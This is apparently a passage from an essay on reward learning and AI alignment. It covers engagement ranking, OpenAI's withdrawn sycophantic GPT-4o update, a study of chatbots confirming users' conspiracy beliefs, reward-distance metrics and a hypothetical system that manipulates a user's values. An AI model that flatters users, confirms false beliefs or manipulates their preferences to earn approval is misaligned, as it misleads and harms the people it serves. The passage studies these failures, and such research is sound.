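Social media companies get plentiful feedback from what users do. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, reposting or lingering on a post for two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) checked whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted.

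In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that the ranking algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Users saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each post, whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. The researchers coded the answers as 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and -1 for no.

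Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall than the posts in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological list's political posts. Earlier tests at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so the ranking raised the measure the company was trying to increase while showing users political posts they rated lower.

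The algorithm's posts also made readers feel more of every emotion the survey asked about. Happiness rose by 0.12 standard deviations, anger by 0.27, anxiety by 0.12 and sadness by 0.09. Whether readers felt better or worse overall depends on how much weight each emotion gets. If the three negative emotions count equally, readers felt better overall only if a standard deviation of happiness counts more than four times as much as a standard deviation of any one of them.

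Giving the results in standard deviations doesn't settle that trade-off, just as the equal-variance rule couldn't settle how to weigh two selves. The 0.06 and the 0.18 measure how far ratings moved, not how much the change mattered to anyone.

Both judgements in this comparison came from users, but at different moments and in different frames of mind. The algorithm drew on what people do while scrolling, whereas the survey asked them to stop and consider each post. The survey answers may not show what users really want either. When Milli and colleagues built a new list from each user's highest-rated posts, it was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But hostility fell almost entirely because the new list had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

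The researchers could build this list from only about twenty posts per user, half of which the engagement algorithm had selected. Participants had to install an extension and answer many questions, and they were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The study shows that clicks and stated wishes can conflict, but it can't show how either would have changed after a year with a different ranking.

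### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI faced a similar conflict on a much larger scale in 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time, and users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them and agreed with almost anything. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, it added that the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. It also noted that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

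Before the release, the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later wrote that this had been the wrong decision.

Here the early judgements came from users rating single replies and from people trying the model for a short time. The later ones came from users who had seen more of its behaviour, and from OpenAI itself. The early and later judges may not have been the same people, so the case doesn't show that individual users changed their minds. It also doesn't show how much harm the thumbs ratings did on their own, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separated their effects.

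The case also provides newer evidence than Carroll and colleagues had in 2024 about training chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI was using such ratings in 2025, although it did not say that it was maximising their total over whole conversations.

### Conversations that may undermine autonomy

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a related conflict in real conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They say a conversation has disempowerment potential if it could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or having acted against their own values. Examples include a chatbot confirming a user's belief that the government is following him, declaring a user's partner a narcissist, or writing every message a user sends to a date.

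Language models classified the conversations and the researchers read only summaries, to protect privacy. Among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common severe form, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076%. Rates were higher on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

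The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of each of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. A system trained to earn such ratings could therefore learn to produce more of these conversations.

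Conversations had a much lower share of thumbs-up than average when the transcript contained signs that the harm had actually occurred. In some of them, the user had sent a message the chatbot wrote for them and then come back to say that it "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. The lower share is partly a result of how the researchers selected these conversations. They identified many of them by the user's regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to give a thumbs-up.

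Users who had come to believe something false gave more thumbs-up than average. In the larger sample, some had adopted elaborate conspiracy theories that the chatbot confirmed, and had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of these theories. Most still held the belief at the end of the conversation and expressed no regret. These users are the closest real counterpart to influenced Bob, who also approved of what had influenced him.

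All these ratings came from users during or soon after the conversation. The researchers couldn't track users across conversations, so they would have missed someone who regretted a decision a month later and never mentioned it to the chatbot. They also don't know how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. People who ask for a firm verdict on their partner may be easier to please in general, and those who leave ratings may differ from those who don't.

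About one in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, so the average error could be low even if errors were large for some of the users who most need accurate estimates.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model used in training would favour disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected those that scored highest with a model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection changed the share of disempowering replies little. This result is better than the users' ratings would suggest, but the reward model still did little to discourage those replies. The prompts were artificial, and the language model used to classify the replies sometimes classified them differently when there was no apparent difference between them.

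### Choosing between conflicting judgements

Neither the later judgement nor the earlier one is the better guide in every case. People usually know more later, as the television buyers did once they had learned whether the product met their requirement. But the later judgement of the users who came to believe in conspiracies includes the false belief. Trusting the earlier judgement would protect those users, but it would also ignore the kidney-study participants who may have worked out what they thought was fair over several sessions.

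A rule that favours more careful judgements also has a problem. Milli and colleagues' users were more deliberate in the survey than when scrolling, yet they still tolerated hostility when it was aimed at the other side. One could regard this tolerance as their considered view or as a prejudice that survived reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that more observations of the same users can't settle which it is.

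The observations also don't show how strong the judgements are relative to each other. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to write a message ending a friendship, then gives it a thumbs-up when she sends the message and a thumbs-down the next day. Counting these as 1 and -1 gives a total of zero, whether she was briefly irritated or lost her oldest friend. If her relief was worth 5 and each day of regret subtracts 1, sending the message was worth it for the first four days and a mistake from the sixth. Her two ratings would be the same if the relief had been worth 50.

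## How accurate the estimates would have to be

An estimate can be badly wrong without changing a decision. The woman who ended a friendship with a chatbot's help may have felt relief worth 5 or 50, with each day of regret subtracting 1. Over three days, sending the message was worth it either way, but over a week it was worth it only if the relief was worth 50. How accurate learned rewards must be therefore depends on the options someone is comparing and the period they cover.

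### A test of the estimated order

Let $J(\pi)$ again be the true sum of real-time rewards under a policy $\pi$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ the estimated sum. For a set of policies and a tolerance $\delta \ge 0$, the estimates are sufficiently correct if, for every two policies in the set,

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi') > \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat J(\pi) > \hat J(\pi').$$

A system that picks the policy with the highest estimate then loses at most $\delta$, because any policy worse than the best one by more than $\delta$ would have a lower estimate than the best one.

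Setting $\delta$ to zero is too strict, because some policies are almost equally good. At a horizon of ten, never influencing Bob totals 100, constantly influencing him totals 800, and showing him the content once and then stopping totals -120. A system that influences him constantly with a probability of 24% and otherwise shows him the content once has an expected total of 100.8, slightly better than never influencing him. If the method estimates influenced Bob's value for the content as 99 instead of 100, that total falls to 98.6 and the method wrongly ranks never influencing him higher. Hardly anyone would care about this mistake, so a usable test needs a positive $\delta$ or a short list of policies.

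Four kinds of error can reverse the order. After we divide out any scale factor common to all selves, the estimate for a self in state $\theta$ is

$$\hat R_\theta = (1+\rho_\theta)R_\theta + b_\theta + e_\theta.$$

Here $\rho_\theta$ is the error in that self's scale, $b_\theta$ is its offset, and $e_\theta$ is the remaining error on each transition. Suppose that no $\rho_\theta$ exceeds $\rho$ in size, no two offsets differ by more than $\Delta$, and no $e_\theta$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size. Suppose also that the system's probabilities for what happens next, including how the person changes, are wrong by at most $p$ per step. Adding up the earlier error bounds, the estimated order of two policies is correct whenever their true totals differ by more than

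$$2H\varepsilon + H\Delta + 2H\rho M + DpH(H-1),$$

where $M$ is the largest size of any true reward and $D$ is the gap between the highest and lowest. For Bob, $M$ is 100 and $D$ is 200. At a horizon of ten, constant influence beats inaction by 700, which gives the following limits.

| Kind of error | Effect on the comparison | Limit if it is the only error |
|---|---|---|
| Single transitions | $20\varepsilon$ | 35 |
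| Difference in offset | $10\Delta$ | 70 |
| Scale | $2{,}000\rho$ | 35% |
| Predicted change, per step | $18{,}000p$ | 3.9% |

Scale errors of 35% in opposite directions would make one self's unit about twice the other's. But all four kinds of error count against the same margin of 700. Errors of 10 on single transitions, 20 in offset, 5% in scale and 1% in prediction can together shift the comparison by 680, nearly the whole margin. These are worst cases, and real errors may partly cancel.

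### Bob's margin

We can calculate the margin more exactly if only one number is in doubt. Let $x$ be influenced Bob's true value for the content, and suppose that the other learned values and the system's predictions are correct. Constant influence beats inaction when

$$-100 + x(H-1) > 10H, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x > \frac{10H+100}{H-1}.$$

| Horizon | Calculation | $x$ must exceed | The learned 100 may be too high by up to |
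|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 130 / 2 | 65 | 35 |
| 10 | 200 / 9 | 22.2 | 77.8 |
| 100 | 1,100 / 99 | 11.1 | 88.9 |

At a horizon of two, the threshold is 120, so inaction is better unless the learned estimate of 100 is too low by more than 20.

This tolerance is specific to the example. If the method had learned a value of only 12 for the content, an overestimate of 0.9 would give the wrong answer at a horizon of 100, because the true value of 11.1 would fall just below the threshold of 11.11. The margins also shrink when other estimates are wrong. At a horizon of three, suppose that influenced Bob's true value is 80. Influence is then better only if natural Bob's objection is no stronger than 130, so the learned objection of 100 can be too weak by at most 30.

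The wide margins at long horizons would help if the errors had a known limit. But as the proofs about feedback showed, choices made within each state put no limit on the difference in offset.

### Why the usual checks are not enough

Researchers most often check a learned reward function by testing how well it predicts choices they held back. This test can't detect a wrong offset, such as the shift that gives influenced Bob 0 for the content and -200 for inaction.

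Researchers can also train a policy on the learned rewards and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a bad reward function can pass this check. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward function ranks A above C and C above B. The agent goes to A, so the reward function seems correct. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least. In Bob's case, running the policy to check it would mean converting him, and afterwards he would say he approved.

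Gleave and colleagues propose comparing reward functions directly with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). To compute it, we first convert each function to a standard form,

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\,m(s') - \gamma\,\bar m,$$

where $m(s)$ is the average reward in state $s$ when the action and the next state are drawn at random, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over randomly drawn states. This removes any potential shaping. We then find the correlation between the two standardised functions over a chosen range of transitions, and the distance is

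$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\text{correlation}}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 when the two functions rise and fall together and 1 when they are exact opposites. For either of the two Bobs, the conversion subtracts his average reward over the two actions. Influenced Bob's 100 and -100 average 0, so they stay as they are. The version with 0 and -200 averages -100, so it also becomes 100 and -100. The EPIC distance between the two versions is therefore 0, although one favours influence from a horizon of three and the other never does. Dividing influenced Bob's rewards by 20 also leaves the distance at 0, but it makes inaction optimal at every horizon.

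Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distance also removes potential shaping, as well as differences in how an action's expected reward is divided among its possible outcomes. One way to do both is to replace each reward with

$$\mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\right],$$

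where $V^\pi(s)$ is the total discounted reward that some fixed policy $\pi$ would collect from $s$ onwards. The next step divides the function by a measure of its overall size, which removes the scale. The last step measures how far apart the two results are.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. For a single reward function, this is the strict version of the test above. They also prove that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. EPIC gives an upper bound on a form of regret, but not this guarantee. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

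Both distances are designed to ignore offset and scale. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls it crucial to treat reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by potential shaping, since they have the same optimal policies. This is right for a single self, but it makes the distances unsuitable for checking each self's reward function separately and then adding up the rewards.

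We can detect a wrong offset for one of Bob's selves if we treat his cognitive state as part of the ordinary state and compare one large reward function covering both selves. With no discounting and equal weight on the four transitions that can occur, the EPIC distance between the original numbers and the version with 0 and -200 is about 0.29. But to measure this distance we need the true rewards of both selves on a common scale, which we don't have.

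A measured distance between reward functions may be hard to interpret even when the true reward is known. Skalse and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm and estimated the distance between its true reward function and a shaped version as 0.90, although the real distance was 0. They estimated the distance to the opposite reward function as 1.71. These estimates put the two functions in the right order, but a cut-off such as "below 0.1" would have wrongly excluded the shaped version.

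Gleave and colleagues suggest that, when no true reward function is available, researchers could group reward models trained in different ways and put more trust in larger groups. This won't help with the zero point, because ten models can be close by this distance and still each have a different offset for influenced Bob. They can also share an offset only because their developers used the same software.

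### Finding a common scale

If choices within each state can't link the two Bobs' values, one option is to use anchors, which are outcomes we assume have the same value for both. Suppose natural Bob values an hour of toothache at -50 and a hot bath at 30. For influenced Bob, a method has learned 0 for the content, -200 for inaction, -150 for the toothache and -70 for the bath. Adding 100 to all his numbers makes both anchors match, and gives 100 for the content and -100 for inaction.

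This fails if his conversion also changed the anchors. Suppose he really enjoys baths 16 units less now, so the method learns -86 for the bath. Matching the anchors then requires stretching his scale by a quarter, which puts the content at 137.5. The error grows from 16 to 37.5 because the content lies outside the range between the anchors. Anchors as extreme as the outcomes in question would reduce this problem, but people's values for extreme outcomes may be the most likely to change in a conversion.

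Money is an appealing anchor because people already use it to compare different things. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) asks annotators how much of a fixed budget they would pay to improve a language model's answer. In its motivating example, one model wins on two prompts out of three, but the other corrects a critical medical error, which is worth more overall. The paper proves that methods using only the order of preferences can't reliably choose the better model, and reports better results from training on the amounts annotators gave.

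For Bob, this approach assumes that a dollar is worth the same before and after his conversion, which would be doubtful if he had come to believe that banks were about to collapse. Payments for improvements reveal only differences in value, so they could fix the unit but not the zero. If each self gets his own fixed budget and the content is the only thing at stake, both Bobs may spend everything they have. Their preferences will then look equally strong, as they do under the equal-range rule.

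We can use gambles to place an outcome between two anchors. Suppose a holiday is worth 150 to both Bobs and the toothache -50. If influenced Bob is indifferent between an hour of the content and a gamble with a 75% chance of the holiday and a 25% chance of the toothache, the content is worth 100. But this assumes that he judges risks as he did before. If he has become more cautious and accepts the gamble only when the chance of the holiday reaches 85%, we would put the content at 120.

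Comparing durations avoids the problem of risk. If influenced Bob says that an hour of the content is worth as much as three hours in a hot bath, and an hour in the bath is worth 30, then the content is worth 90. This assumes that the third hour in the bath is as good as the first, and that both selves agree on what counts as neutral. If the third hour is worth nothing to him, the content is worth only 60. The threshold at a horizon of three is 65, so whether influence is optimal would depend on how much he values the third hour.

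We could instead let one self judge life in both states. In the example, Bob returns to his natural state whenever the system does nothing, so he could compare ordinary days with days he spent as a conspiracy theorist. This would put both states on one scale, natural Bob's. He may rate his influenced days low because he is ashamed of them, even if he enjoyed them. We could ask him only how the days felt, but that would leave out his values, and he might misremember the feelings. If influenced Bob made the same comparison and gave a different answer, we would have two exchange rates and no reason yet to prefer either.

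The definition of a reward function would also have to change. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can express a preference about being influenced, but only indirectly, through the rewards for the system's actions. They suggest letting a reward function evaluate a change from one cognitive state to another.

To compare people who use rating scales differently, survey researchers ask each person to rate short descriptions of fictional people, called anchoring vignettes, on the same scale they use for their own lives. Suppose a woman rates the health of "Tom, who can walk for twenty minutes but can't climb stairs" at 6 before her hip operation and 4 afterwards. Tom's description hasn't changed, so we might conclude that her standards have risen and add 2 to her own later ratings. With several vignettes describing better and worse health, we could also tell whether her scale had stretched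 as well as shifted.

The correction assumes that she rates Tom by the same standards as herself, and that she understands his description the same way both times. After struggling with stairs herself, she may picture Tom's life more vividly, in which case her new rating reflects a changed opinion about Tom. The problem is worse for Bob, because his values changed. After his conversion, he would give a higher rating to a vignette about a man who reads conspiracy theories all day, and correcting for that would remove the change we wanted to measure. A vignette about back pain avoids this, but he may not rate pain by the same standards he uses to judge what he reads.

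Simple calibration questions have a similar limitation. A researcher could ask Bob to rate the warmth of the same bowl of water each month, to see whether he had started giving more extreme numbers in general. Using his answers to correct for this would mean assuming that any change in how he rates water carries over to how he rates the content.

All these methods need something that stays the same while the person changes. Researchers can partly test this by using more anchors than they need. Some offset and scale will always fit two anchors, but may not fit a third. A poor fit shows that at least one anchor has changed in value. A good fit is weaker evidence that the anchors have stayed the same, because a conversion that dulled all Bob's other pleasures and pains equally would look like a change of scale.

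### Acting only when the order is clear

Calibration will probably give a range of possible values instead of one number. A cautious system could then depart from inaction only when the policies rank in the same order across the whole range. Suppose each of Bob's four values may be wrong by up to 20. At a horizon of ten, constant influence is worth at least $-120 + 9 \times 80 = 600$ and inaction at most $10 \times 30 = 300$, so influence ranks higher across the whole range. At a horizon of three, influence could be worth as little as 40 and inaction as much as 90, so the system should leave Bob alone or collect more feedback.

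An agent choosing between policies should compare them under the same possible errors instead of calculating a separate range for each. If both selves' values are too high or too low by the same unknown amount of up to 40, influence is worth between 400 and 1,200 at a horizon of ten, and inaction is worth between -300 and 500. These ranges overlap, but influence is worth 700 more in every case because the shared error cancels.

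This rule reduces the risk from inaccurate estimates without changing the objective. With errors of up to 20, it would still turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist at a horizon of ten. It also favours inaction whenever the evidence is unclear, so Diana would stay on her couch if nobody knew how much she would enjoy exercising.

*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* asks, more generally, how best to optimise a learned reward function that we know is within a certain distance of the ideal one. One answer is to stop optimising early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measure the difference between two reward functions as an angle. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Its total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Each reward function therefore corresponds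 to a direction in the space of frequencies, and moving a policy in that direction increases its total reward. Once we ignore any components that no policy can affect, the angle between two reward functions is zero when they rank all policies identically.

At first, moving towards higher learned reward usually raises the true reward too. But the system can't choose any frequencies it likes, and when it reaches the edge of what is possible it must turn and follow the edge. After the turn it may still be gaining learned reward while losing true reward. Suppose we know that the angle between the two functions is at most $\omega$. If the next change in policy makes an angle of $\phi$ with the learned reward, its angle with the true reward is at most $\phi + \omega$. The change is sure to raise the true reward as long as

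$$\phi + \omega < 90^\circ.$$

With $\omega = 30^\circ$, the system can keep making changes until the next one would be at an angle of 60° or more to the learned reward.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a learned reward eventually lowers the true reward. They used grids, trees and random environments, and generated both rewards at random. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward eventually fell as optimisation continued. The problem was less severe for agents that gave little weight to the future. Randomly generated rewards may not reproduce the errors that occur when rewards are learned from people, so the percentage isn't an estimate of how often this would happen with a chatbot.

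Early stopping gives up real improvements when the learned function is more accurate than guaranteed. Another method takes a set of possible true reward functions and trains the policy whose worst-case reward across that set is highest.

To use either method on the real-time sum, we would need a limit on the angle for a reward function covering both Bobs, because a separate limit for each Bob doesn't constrain their relative offset. Stopping early also doesn't make the influence milder. A partly trained system might convert Bob in 30% of runs, but it would convert him fully in those runs.

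### Requiring every self to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that needs no common scale. It accepts a policy only if every self that the system could bring about considers it at least as good as inaction. Let $G_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a whole run under policy $\pi$ when the self in state $\theta$ judges every step. The condition is

$$G_\theta(\pi) \ge G_\theta(\text{inaction}) \quad\text{for every } \theta.$$

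From the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be made better for one self without making it worse for another. This objective is called ParetoUD, where UD stands for unambiguous desirability. Multiplying one self's rewards by a positive number multiplies both sides of that self's condition by the same number. With a fixed horizon, adding a constant to those rewards adds the same amount to both sides, so neither change affects whether a policy passes.

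Their example is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to do either. The cook and the teacher would each prefer their own career, but they and the present Taylor all think that staying stuck is the worst outcome. ParetoUD allows the system to encourage either career, and Carroll and colleagues leave the choice arbitrary. They suggest that a future rule might share the gains fairly among the selves, but some ways of doing that would need a common scale again.

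ParetoUD rules out influencing Bob, because natural Bob prefers inaction. It also rules out influence when both selves prefer inaction but the real-time sum favours influence. But a single objection can block a policy. Tired Diana objects to the nudge, so the trainer must leave her alone however much her energised self would gain. Carroll and colleagues say that inaction will be the only acceptable policy in many settings, and that this may be a reason to reconsider building the system at all. It is also unclear what inaction would mean for a news feed, which has to show something.

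Agreement among the selves doesn't guarantee that the influence is benign. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. The system can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD accepts this over a horizon of two or more steps, and the paper marks the result as hard to assess.

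The rule still requires accurate judgements within each state. Natural Bob prefers inaction by 110 per step, so errors of less than 55 in each of his two values can't hide his objection, but smaller errors could hide a milder one. The method could also record false objections. If twenty selves would all benefit from a policy, and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly recorded as objecting, there is only a 36% chance that all twenty will appear to agree. The rule also needs the judgement of every self the system could produce, including those that nobody has yet been able to question.

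### Whether reward functions are the right target

All these rules assume that a reward function, or one for each cognitive state, can represent a person's evaluations. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and their co-authors dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some values may have no common measure even within one person at one time. Reward learning would then suit only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. For broader tasks, they think an AI system should follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate those standards.

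*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) suggests that an annotator who says one reply is better than another is judging whether the reply is good of its kind, which may reveal little about what the eventual user wants. If so, it is a mistake to treat thousands of such judgements as samples of Bob's reward function, even before any question of scale arises.

Roles could also explain why Bob's and Diana's cases seem so different despite having identical numbers. Most people expect a personal trainer to urge them to exercise, but don't expect a news app to convert them to a conspiracy theory. A standard based on the role can reflect these expectations.

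One reply is that standards don't remove the need for accurate judgements. A trainer meant to encourage its clients without harassing them must still estimate how much Diana minds another nudge and how she will feel about it later. Carroll and colleagues also say that a reward function can represent any behaviour a standard requires if it can depend on the whole history, though a reward function may not be the best way to represent that behaviour. But such a reward function would be a record of the standard, and its numbers would no longer measure how good each moment was for Bob.

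The objection also affects how to interpret a range of exchange rates between selves. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* includes ranges of values and incomplete rankings among its alternatives to a single number. If we are unsure whether one unit of influenced Bob's reward is worth half a unit of natural Bob's or two units, better calibration may narrow the range. But if Bob's two ways of life have no common measure, the range will stay wide however much feedback we collect, and a system that waits for a clear order before acting may wait indefinitely.
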